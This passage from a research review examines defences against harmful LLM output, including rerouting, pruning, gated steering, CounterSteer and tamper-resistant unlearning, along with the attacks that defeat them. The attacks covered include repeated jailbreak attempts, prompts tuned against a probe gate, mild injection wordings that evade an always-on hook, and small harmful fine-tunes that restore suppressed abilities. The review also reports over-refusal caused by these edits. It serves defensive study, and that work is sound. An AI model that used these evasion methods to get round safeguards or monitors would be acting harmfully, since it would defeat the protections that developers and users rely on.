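If each of $k = 6$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p = 0.387$, at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. Simko and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the six settings worked, and 37 of 41 requests (90.2%) were broken. The attempts were therefore close to independent. A defence that stops most single attempts may still fail against someone who keeps trying.

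Those rates come from a classifier supplied with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. Under StrongREJECT, which also scores whether an answer is specific and useful, attacks succeeded on only 12 of the 41 requests. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench classifier's verdict tends to depend on the first words of an answer, even if the rest is nonsense. This especially affects results for rerouting, because its answers often begin on the harmful subject and then become incoherent. An attacker who gets such an answer has bypassed the refusal but may not have learned anything.

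Bosco and Srinivasan found a more extreme case when they applied CAST to Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. Their judge gave the attacks a 100% success rate, but only about 10% of the answers to harmful requests were coherent. The steering had garbled the rest, and the judge counted the garbled text as compliance.

Simko and colleagues also examined a central assumption of rerouting, that harmful content produces much the same activations however the text is written. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers and made variants of each in unfamiliar formats and other languages. For each variant, they measured how far the training had moved the activations, compared with the distance for the original text. Their measure keeps the worst variant of each request:

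$$\text{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A(i)} \frac{d(h'_a, h_a)}{d(h'_i, h_i)}.$$

Here $h$ is an activation in the original model, $h'$ is the corresponding activation in the rerouted model, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $A(i)$ is the set of variants of text $i$. A value near 1 means that the training affects the variants as strongly as the original text. Rerouting scored 0.63 with straight-line distance and 0.49 with cosine-based distance. The disruption carries over to unfamiliar formats, but in the worst cases it is only about half to two thirds as large as for the original text.

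They proposed a training loss that also pushes harmful activations away from benign ones and towards each other, and generated difficult harmful examples by attacking the model during training. This raised the two scores to 0.80 and 0.70. The attack with six settings succeeded on 2 of the 41 requests according to StrongREJECT, but still on 31 according to HarmBench's classifier. Better training can therefore make the answers much less useful to an attacker, even when most of them still begin as if the model were complying.

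### Pruned models under attack

Orgad and colleagues describe eight attacks on models they had pruned with B-TAP. Three need only a chat window, one needs control over how the answer begins, and one needs gradients. The other three change the model's weights by removing refusal, fine-tuning on harmful examples, or fine-tuning on harmless ones.

The researchers report that pruning reduced harmfulness under the additional attacks much as it had under prefilling and refusal ablation. The results also don't depend on one particular way of starting an answer, because the openings they used to choose the pruning settings came from a version of the model that no longer refused, while those in the final tests came from earlier work by Qi and colleagues.

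Most of these attacks work by getting past refusal. Pruning doesn't rely on refusal, so it makes sense that its effect survives them. An attacker who knew about the pruning would instead look for prompts that draw harmful answers from the remaining weights, and the gradient-based attack comes closest to this. Those weights can still produce some harmful answers, since the pruned models scored between 0.13 and 0.46 under the hardest attack on requests from outside the search.

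Orgad and colleagues chose their settings to show that harmful output can be separated from other abilities, not to reduce it as far as possible. Stronger pruning might leave less for an attacker to exploit while harming ordinary performance more. Their scores can't be compared directly with the rates for rerouting, because an average score of 0.35 could mean that about a third of the answers were fully harmful or that nearly all were partly harmful.

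### Harm that looks benign at one layer

A gate gives the attacker another target. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) set out to compare a constant steering vector, CAST, AlphaSteer, and a steering vector controlled by a probe under the same conditions. It used five attacks, with 40 prompts for each of four and 20 for the fifth. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and now says that the empirical results are unsupported, so the attack success rates can't be trusted or used to judge which defence is best.

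The paper also contains a theoretical argument, which Mitra says doesn't depend on the experiments. Let $h$ be the activation that a gate reads at one layer, and let $R$ be a reference for benign activations, such as an average or a subspace. The gate opens if the similarity between them is too low:

$$\text{gate}(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(h, R) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

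If a harmful request produces an activation with $s(h,R) \ge \tau$, the gate classifies it as benign and stays shut, so the hook does nothing. Mitra extends this to gates that check every generated token, as long as each new activation also looks benign.

The argument is sound for a simple gate, but it nearly follows from the definition of a gate, since a test that reads only $h$ can't respond to anything $h$ doesn't reveal. It matters in practice only if attackers can find requests that exploit this, and Mitra's evidence that they can came from the experiments with the faulty code.

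Such requests are certainly possible in principle. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, and the gate reduces them to one score, so many different activations get the same score. An attacker who controls the activations could choose freely among these, but one limited to prompts has to find words that produce a suitable activation and still lead the model to write the harmful answer.

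The attack could fail on the second condition, because writing the answer may require the same signal that the gate reads. Hiding the signal would then also prevent the harm. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for recognising harm barely overlap with those for producing it, which gives some reason to doubt that the signal is required. A prompt might therefore suppress recognition and leave production intact, though they didn't test whether any prompt does so.

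The argument also depends on the restriction to one layer. Information that is hard to read at one layer or token may be clear at another, and a model can't write a specific harmful answer if its activations contain no trace of the subject at any point. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a probe that reads every layer throughout the exchange, like the one whose compute requirements Cunningham and colleagues calculated. It may apply only partly to AlphaSteer, because Sheng and colleagues learned a separate matrix for each steered layer, and an attack would have to look benign at all of those layers.

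Mitra's proof has another gap, because it treats two different failures as equivalent. In the first, the activation may lie close to the benign reference, so the hook does not intervene. In the second, the activation may lie outside the reference, but a learned method such as AlphaSteer applies a correction in the wrong direction or of the wrong size. The proof concludes that no intervention takes place in either case, but in the second the hook does intervene. A better-trained correction could fix the second failure without reading another layer, so the proof covers only the first.

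As a remedy, Mitra proposes reading the model's activations as it begins to answer. A linear probe scores the average activations of the first five generated tokens at one layer. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer and returns a refusal. AlphaSteer would handle requests whose harm is visible in the prompt, and the probe would catch those whose harm becomes apparent only once the model starts to comply.

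Mitra's own argument applies to the remedy too, because the new probe also reads a single layer. An attack would pass if it looked benign at that layer during the first five tokens, or if it delayed the harmful content until after them. Still, the attacker now has to hide the harm at two different times, which should be harder.

Earlier work gives some support to the idea of a conditional block. Zou and colleagues trained probes to halt harmful output, and the better one reduced the average success rate across plain harmful requests and four attacks from 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama 3 and from 80.6% to 14.3% in Mistral. Rerouting reduced the same averages to 3.1% and 11.2%. The attackers in that test didn't know about the probe, and Zou and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily.

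### Attacks tuned to the gate

Bosco and Srinivasan tested the crucial assumption more directly. In their experiments, the attacker can tune a prompt against the detector but can't change the detector or the model's weights. The detector is a linear probe that reads one layer and scores each prompt once, much like the gates in Mitra's argument. They ran their most detailed tests on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model.

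| Model | Attack | Harmful requests | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Chat window only, first wrapper | 200 | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Chat window only, second wrapper | 200 | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Chat window only, third wrapper | 200 | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Gradients | 100 | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Tuned to the gate | 100 | 15.0% | 1.0% |
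| Mistral 7B | Gradients | 100 | 41.0% | 18.0% |

The attack tuned to the gate was mainly meant to evade the detector, but the detector fired on all 100 prompts. This is good evidence against reading Mitra's argument as proof that such a gate can't work in practice. There may be activations that the gate would misclassify as benign, but this attacker couldn't find a prompt that produced them.

The fall from 15.0% to 1.0% is weaker evidence than the detector's perfect record. The attack was not strong on this model, since 85 of the 100 attempts failed even without the gate. It also did worse than the gradient-based attack both with and without the gate, perhaps because trying to fool the detector made it less effective at producing harmful answers.

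The same tuned attack did weaken the detector on a transformer, so the result may not apply to the most widely used models. The difference is surprising because Bosco and Srinivasan found the same refusal representation in both kinds of model. Harmfulness may be harder to hide in Falcon-Mamba's activations, or the attack's search may work less well on a state-space model, in which case a better search might succeed. A fair comparison would need attacks that are about equally strong on both models before the defender adds a gate.

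The wrappers revealed a different weakness, in the steering itself. Under the third wrapper, 30% of requests still got a harmful answer. The rate was the same when the researchers removed the gate and steered every prompt, so missed detections can't explain the failures. The steering was either too weak or in the wrong direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a second steering direction helped against this wrapper but didn't generalise to other attacks. On Mistral, gated steering gave no improvement against the same kind of wrapper.

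For this reason, a developer may gain little from steering after a detection. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their gate only matches a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. The fixed refusal would be safer if the detector fires on a request that steering fails to stop. The researchers present their gate as a way to study refusal in different architectures and don't claim it protects better than the simple rule.

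### A hook with no gate to fool

A developer could also avoid attacks on the gate by leaving it out. Russinovich (2026) tested this in *CounterSteer* for a different problem, indirect prompt injection. This affects agents, models that act through tools such as email or web search. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that retrieves the text may follow them as if they came from the user.

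CounterSteer's hook changes the activations of every token in the retrieved text. For each model, Russinovich computed a direction $\hat d$ by comparing cases in which the model followed an injected instruction with cases in which it didn't. At a few chosen layers, the hook replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat d \rVert},$$

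where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along $\hat d$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The subtraction makes the text look less like an instruction to the model. The division and multiplication then restore the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction.

This design suits prompt injection because an agent should normally treat retrieved text as information, so the hook can act on all of it without checking whether it is dangerous. But harmful requests arrive in the same part of the input as harmless ones, so applying a refusal vector to every user message would bring back the over-refusal that gates are meant to prevent.

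Russinovich tested an attacker who revises the injected text after seeing how the defended agent responds. The attacker's success fell from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's initial texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, so six rounds of revision added only 2.8 percentage points.

This result doesn't seem to depend on leaving out the gate. AGRI, which uses a probe to decide when to intervene, held the same attacker to 14.3% on gpt-oss-20b. In a separate test without attacks, however, the agent completed 78.0% as many tasks with AGRI as it did undefended, compared with 90.6% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI gave less protection than CounterSteer but didn't reduce performance on harmless tasks.

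In another test, Russinovich gave a white-box attacker the exact direction and strength that the hook used, and the attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. But even on the undefended model, the attacker's optimised texts worked in only 22 of 52 cases, compared with 26 for ordinary injected instructions, so optimisation had added nothing. The low success rate against the hook is encouraging, but like the first white-box results for rerouting, it comes from the defence's designer and depends on how good the attack was.

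The hook failed most clearly when the attacker tried to change the information the agent passed to a tool, rather than which tool it called. An attacker who could see only the agent's outputs tried 24 wordings for each of 18 cases. At least one wording worked in 13 cases, compared with all 18 on the undefended model. The hook still reduced the success rate per attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%. When the attacker tried to make the agent call a different tool, they succeeded in only 3 of 18 cases.

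The most effective wordings were bland corrections that didn't sound like commands. Russinovich had built the direction mainly from instructions that claimed authority, so these corrections contained too little of the pattern that the hook suppresses. An attacker can therefore exploit the strength of an always-on hook much as they would a gate's threshold, by making the input mild enough to get through.

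This failure also supports the concern behind Mitra's argument, though in a different setting. Linear probes couldn't detect the agent's decision to follow these corrections at any of the places Russinovich examined before the agent began to write. The decision became detectable only as the agent wrote the altered information. A gate using the same kind of probe at those earlier places would have missed it, even if it had monitored several layers.

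Detecting the decision later didn't solve the problem, because steering the agent while it was writing failed to remove the behaviour. SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of the model, was the only tested defence that solved the problem. The same search succeeded against it in 1 of 18 cases, although SecAlign's training had included the kinds of wording the search used.

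## Does the block survive fine-tuning and other changes to the weights?

Someone who can change a model's weights can get past a block without a clever prompt, by leaving out a hook or training an edited model until the harmful answers return. They can keep trying on their own machines, where no provider can notice the attempts or close their account. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that controls on inputs and outputs can't constrain such a user, and concludes that open models have few defences and many weaknesses.

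In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if it is impossible or much harder to remove by changing the weights. They distinguish the average case, in which an ordinary user accidentally weakens a model's protection while customising it, from the worst case, in which an adversary tries to remove that protection. A block can be good enough for the average case and still fail in the worst case.

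### Losing the block by accident

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples, such as a company's own work, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. To test this, Orgad and colleagues took each model they had pruned with B-TAP, along with its unpruned version, and fine-tuned both on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then made harmful requests with no further attack. The table gives average harmfulness on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. The scores before fine-tuning come from plain English requests in another of their experiments.

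| Model | Unpruned, before → after training | Pruned, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

After training, the pruned Llama scored 88% lower on harmfulness than the unpruned one, but the largest Qwen model scored only 32% lower with pruning than without. Orgad and colleagues say that harmfulness rose much less in the pruned models, which is true of Llama but not of the largest Qwen model. There, it rose by 0.140 with pruning and 0.129 without, which is about the same given the variation between runs. Pruning made that model safer before training but didn't slow the loss of safety during it.

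Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal, so its effect depends on how much harmful ability the model still has when it stops refusing. This may be why the largest Qwen model did worst, since it also kept the most harmful ability when the researchers combined pruning with their hardest attack.

On a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider can keep a gated hook in place, but the customer's training changes the activations that the gate reads. A threshold chosen for the original model may no longer suit the fine-tuned one, so the provider should at least recheck the gate after each training run.

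### Thirty harmful examples

To test hostile fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the original and pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers. They checked the examples by hand and used separate requests to make the attack as effective as they could. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, with and without the attacker also controlling how the answer began.

According to the main text, fine-tuning "largely restores" the harmful output, but the recovery is partial. The recovery appears more complete on some measures than on others because some answers had the form of a harmful answer without the substance.

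For example, the researchers asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews. The Llama model fine-tuned without pruning described how the tool would invent reviewers and listed the sites it would support. The pruned and fine-tuned version only named the tool and described its purpose in a sentence. StrongREJECT scored the answers 0.95 and 0.81, a small difference given how much less the second answer contained. On a request for a poem praising genocide, the pruned model wrote a condemnation and scored 0.47, while the unpruned model praised the genocide and scored 0.36.

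Because StrongREJECT overrated such answers, the researchers had a language model rate how useful each one would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10, based only on what the tested model had added to the attacker's opening words. After fine-tuning, the median was 9 for all three unpruned models. Pruning lowered the scores in every model, with more answers rated between 1 and 4.

Pruning therefore still has some effect after a small hostile fine-tune. The evidence for empty answers is weaker than the evidence for recovery, because the published examples all come from Llama and the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern. The number of fine-tuning examples also matters more than the choice of judge. Real attackers could collect far more than 30, and the experiment doesn't show how many they would need for a full recovery.

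### Suppressed output and erased knowledge

Thirty examples contain too little information to teach a model how to answer roughly 150 requests on subjects from malware to hate speech, so most of the knowledge in the recovered answers must have survived the pruning. Orgad and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they distinguish disrupting harmful output, which is their aim, from erasing what the model knows. Their finding that pruned models can still explain why a request is harmful also fits this conclusion.

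One way to distinguish suppression from erasure is to compare relearning with learning for the first time:

$$r = \frac{\text{training needed to restore the ability in the edited model}}{\text{training needed to teach it to a model that never had it}}.$$

$r$ should be near 1 if the edit erased the ability, and much smaller if the edit only suppressed it. Few researchers can afford this comparison because it requires training a second model that is similar in every other respect.

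Pruned Llama regained part of the ability without any training. Under an attack that needs only a long prompt, its harmfulness score rose from almost zero to as much as 0.28. At one intermediate prompt length, it scored slightly higher than the unpruned model (0.245 against 0.218). The two pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every length.

Unlearning methods, which aim to remove knowledge from a model, have also often only suppressed it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight such methods to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They measured that knowledge with part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%. They then tried five attacks through prompts and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. They report that fine-tuning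 can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

The table covers four of the methods: representation rerouting; RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise; Erasure of Language Memory (ELM); and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning. The last column shows ratings, from 0 to 1, of the model's written answers on a general test.

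| Method | Biology accuracy | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

How well rerouting holds up depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Rerouting reduced biology accuracy by 44 points. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. A company that tested only prompt attacks could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

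Che and colleagues also give each method an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{\big[K(M) - K(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{K(M) - K_{\text{random}}},$$

where $K$ is biology accuracy, $U$ is general usefulness, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the edited one. A score of 1 means that the model knows no more biology than a random guesser and has lost nothing else. Rerouting has the best score, 0.96, but the formula includes no attack, so a method can score almost perfectly while leaving the knowledge easy to recover.

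Multiple-choice questions are an indirect measure, since a model can pick the right option without being able to write usable instructions. The fine-tuning attacks more likely recovered existing knowledge than taught it. They used biology papers, which could teach the model something new, but a few steps of training are unlikely to teach most of what the test covers.

### Training against a simulated attacker

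TAR is the clear exception in that table. In Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the defender begins with an ordinary unlearned model and then practises against fine-tuning. In each round, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model for up to 64 steps. The defender measures how much dangerous knowledge the attacked copy has recovered, then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. The goal is

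$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model stays safe after an attack. The second is low when the model still works on ordinary text, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. The researchers ran 750 rounds for each area of dangerous knowledge.

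The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When the researchers rewarded the model for raising the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. This version resembles shallow refusal training. Rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens, worked better and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attacker's training.

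"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model answered 70.5% of biosecurity questions correctly. RMU, an unlearning method, reduced this to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to 64.9% on average, recovering 86% of the lost accuracy. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them, a recovery of 17%. TAR was less reliable against some attacks that train only a small set of added weights.

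TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three areas tested, and it can harm written answers much more. Che and colleagues found that their TAR models often struggled with basic fluency, which explains the score of 0.12 in the table. Some of TAR's apparent strength may therefore come from damage to the model, since a model that can barely write is hard to misuse.

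Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals, which is closer to blocking harmful output than removing expert knowledge is, but the benefit was much smaller. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded on average 63.9% of the time with TAR, according to their table (their text gives 61.7%). The rate was 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 8B, which had only refusal training, and 84.8% for the version with representation rerouting, even though rerouting had greatly reduced the success of prompt attacks.

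### When small changes to the test break the defence

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, which had both seemed durable. RepNoise trains a model's activations on harmful text to look like random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the current version mentions only hundreds.

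The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with the same model, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and used five random seeds. They found that trying different seeds could be enough to make either RepNoise or TAR fail. Other small changes, such as running the same attack with different training software or changing the format of the test questions, could also make the defences much less effective.

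These failures are serious because the researchers mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence's developers claimed it could resist. As with repeated prompts, an attacker needs only one successful run, so the worst result matters more than the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but they recommend narrower claims, like the rating of a safe, which can certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A model developer could state how much training, and of what kind, a block has withstood.

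Later work makes such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open models under a common procedure and covers both accidental and hostile changes. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout the fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it. A single final score would not show that one defence lasted ten times as long as another if both ended up equally broken.

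### Can a better location make relearning harder?

If a model retrieves a fact with one set of components and turns it into an answer with another, disabling the second set leaves the fact in place. A little training may then be enough to reconnect it to the output. An edit to the components that retrieve the fact should be harder to reverse. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) aims for this by using an understanding of how a model recalls facts to choose what to edit. The place where a fact is easiest to change may not be where the change lasts longest, so the earlier finding that localisation doesn't predict where an edit works best doesn't rule this approach out.

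*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the idea by arguing that how long an edit takes to undo depends on which weights it changes, not just on the total distance between the old and new weights. A large edit can fall mostly on weights that ordinary tasks need, which damages the model without making the unwanted knowledge hard to restore. A small edit can be more robust if it changes weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoids those that matter for everything else.

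B-TAP selects its weights in a similar way but still lost much of its effect after 30 examples. A selective edit may be harder to undo than an indiscriminate one of the same size, but selectivity alone evidently isn't enough to make a block durable.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) looks for durable directions in a model's activations instead of durable weights. It argues that an attacker can most easily undo changes along the dominant directions, along which activations vary most. It therefore removes these directions before calculating the unlearning loss, much as AlphaSteer projects out the directions found in activations from benign prompts. Training then acts mainly on the remaining minor directions.

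*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on where an edit is made. In a controlled test with a memorised secret, the researchers edited different parts of the model, then measured how many training steps on the secret it took for the model to give it a probability above 90%. It took one step after an edit to the value matrices, which are part of attention, three after an edit to an MLP, and two after an edit to the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The unedited model also took two steps.

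Training on the secret itself is a severe test, since an attacker who can do that already has the secret. A model that had never seen the secret might also learn it in a few steps, so the step counts alone don't show whether the edit suppressed the secret or erased it. A probe provides better evidence of suppression, because it could still detect the memorised text perfectly in the edited model.

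These results don't settle whether localisation helps, partly because researchers rarely know which weights store a piece of knowledge. When an edit fails, they can't tell whether it missed those weights or whether changing them wouldn't have helped anyway. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods find the right weights, which should help separate the two explanations.

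### Deciding before training what the model will know

A developer can avoid the search by filtering text on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning then has to teach the subject instead of uncovering it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this approach, compares it with circuit-breaking, and presents filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open models.

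The attacks in that work ran for as many as 10,000 steps, far more than the 16 that could undo unlearning in the tests by Che and colleagues, though the models and training data differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200, or two cents a step, so the attack is cheap, at least on a small model. The cost on a larger model depends on the price of each step and the number of steps needed. The post's author knows of no rigorous study of how these grow with model size for different safeguards.

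Filtering also works much better for some harms than others. Instructions for making a weapon depend on specialised facts that a filter can remove. Hate speech depends mostly on ordinary language and on attitudes found all over the internet, so a model could probably write it after very little training even if the developer had removed every explicit example. A user could also paste missing facts into the prompt. To filter the data of an existing model, a developer would have to retrain it from scratch.

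*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes keeping dangerous material in the pretraining data but confining what the model learns from it to a chosen set of weights, which the developer then deletes. This method aims to create a separation deliberately, whereas B-TAP has to find one that training happened to produce, and that separation was poor in the base version of Llama.

Such weights would also suit a conditional block. A company could keep them in its hosted model, let a gate switch them off for dangerous requests, and delete them from any version it releases. The gate would then control components whose role the developer had chosen in advance. The released version's protection would depend on how much of the dangerous knowledge had spread to the remaining weights, because an attacker could use that knowledge to relearn the rest faster.

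## How are safety and benign capability validated?

A defender who installs a block claims that harmful requests now fail and that ordinary users lose little. But the model may refuse a harmless request it could have answered (over-refusal), or try to answer it and do worse than before (loss of capability). Either can happen without the other, so testers have to measure both.

### Over-refusal and lost capability

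General instructions, such as those in Alpaca, are an easy test of over-refusal. XSTest is harder because its harmless questions sound dangerous. To measure capability, testers use tasks with checkable answers: MMLU and TriviaQA for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP for short programs, and IFEval for instructions that software can verify, such as length limits.

Some capability benchmarks can't detect over-refusal. MMLU is multiple-choice, and the standard testing software compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters and takes the highest, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation can still get full marks. GSM8K requires a written solution, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. CAST's scores of zero on GSM8K, which Sheng and colleagues blamed on a misfiring gate, are therefore weak evidence of the models' mathematical ability.

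Kasliwal and colleagues ran MMLU and GSM8K on two of the six models they edited with C-ΔΘ. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on MMLU, scoring 59.6% before editing and 58.7–59.5% afterwards. On GSM8K, it scored 76.6% before and 74.8–77.3% afterwards. Llama 3.2 3B lost more. The table lists its edits in order of strength $\alpha$, the factor that multiplies the change in the weights.

| Edit to Llama 3.2 3B | Strength | MMLU | GSM8K |
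|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7% | 77.4% |
| Sexual | 1.6 | 60.5% | 76.3% |
| Health | 1.75 | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| Legal | 2.0 | 60.1% | 75.3% |
| Hate | 2.5 | 59.5% | 75.7% |
| Crime | 3.6 | 55.7% | 75.0% |

The crime edit lowered the model's MMLU score by 6.0 points, although the edited model refused only 1.8% of harmless instructions. A test of over-refusal alone would have missed this loss. Kasliwal and colleagues say in their discussion that utility changed by less than 1%, but their results for this model contradict that.

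The loss on MMLU grows with the strength of the edit, which suggests that the crime edit did the most damage because it was the strongest. But category and strength vary together, so these results can't separate their effects. Testing the crime edit at several strengths would separate them. Chance is unlikely to explain the MMLU losses, because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions. GSM8K has only 1,319, which gives each score a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so its losses of 1.1 to 3.0 points could partly be noise.

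Orgad and colleagues tested B-TAP on a much broader set of benchmarks and found the largest drop in instruction following. Broad testing helps catch damage that affects only a few abilities. When they pruned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to limit emergent misalignment from advice about extreme sports, its coding scores fell significantly while most other abilities held up.

A benchmark is a less fair test if researchers also used it to design the intervention. Orgad and colleagues chose their pruning settings partly by TriviaQA accuracy, so the small drop on that test probably understates the loss somewhat. They used Alpaca both for the examples that protect ordinary abilities and for the instructions in one measure of helpfulness. The other benchmarks are fairer tests because the researchers did not use them to choose the weights or the settings.

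Pruned Llama refused most harmless questions about financial advice, which none of the standard benchmarks would have shown. The share of these questions that got a long answer fell by 74 points, from 86.4% to 12.1%. Refusals rose by 68 points, so counting only refusals slightly understates how much help users lost.

Pruning also affected the models' judgement of what is harmful. The researchers asked the models whether each request was harmful and supplied a neutral opening for the answer to get past refusals. Pruning raised the share of harmless requests that Llama wrongly called harmful from 2% to 32%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this error rose from 0% to 8%, and the share of harmful requests it recognised fell from 99% to 90%. Orgad and colleagues describe the ability to detect harm as largely intact, which is fair for harmful requests, but a company that used pruned Llama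 to moderate other people's text would get many false alarms.

Earlier work on steering had found that making a model safer could reduce its general ability. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplified a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted attacks better, but its scores fell across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. A gate can prevent this loss when it stays shut, so it makes sense to measure capability and false alarms on the same harmless inputs.

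### Steering vectors meant for something else

A company may also steer a model for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as making it more open or less flattering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether such vectors change how easily attacks succeed. They built each one from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and another shows its opposite. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers:

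$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(p_i, y_i^{+}) - h(p_i, y_i^{-})\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that shows the trait, and $y_i^{-}$ is the opposite answer. A hook added this vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and negative strengths steer away from the trait.

The researchers tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple attacks that need only a chat window. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 points, but some changes were much larger. Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised that rate from 4% to 42% without an attack, and the rate reached 80% with an attack.

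Vectors for flattery and openness generally made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which makes intuitive sense. Less intuitively, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made attacks less successful. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also reduced attack success, but it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so a tester who looked only at attacks could mistake it for a safety improvement.

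Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the overlap between each vector and the model's refusal direction. They measured how much attack success changed per unit of steering strength, then fitted a line for each model:

$$\text{change in attack success per unit of strength} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r),$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the overlap accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors under one of the attacks. In the largest Qwen model, $\gamma_1$ was −193. If two vectors differed by 0.1 in their cosine with the refusal direction, the line predicts a difference of about 19 points in attack success at strength 1, and 29 points at strength 1.5. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

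The correlations are strong, but each line is fitted to few vectors (about nine for the smallest model, judging by its reported p-value). The lines were steeper in larger models, and Li and colleagues conclude that those models are more sensitive to the overlap. But the cosine doesn't account for vector length, and longer vectors have a larger effect at the same strength. If vectors in larger models tend to be longer, that alone could make the lines steeper.

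To test whether the overlap causes the change, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

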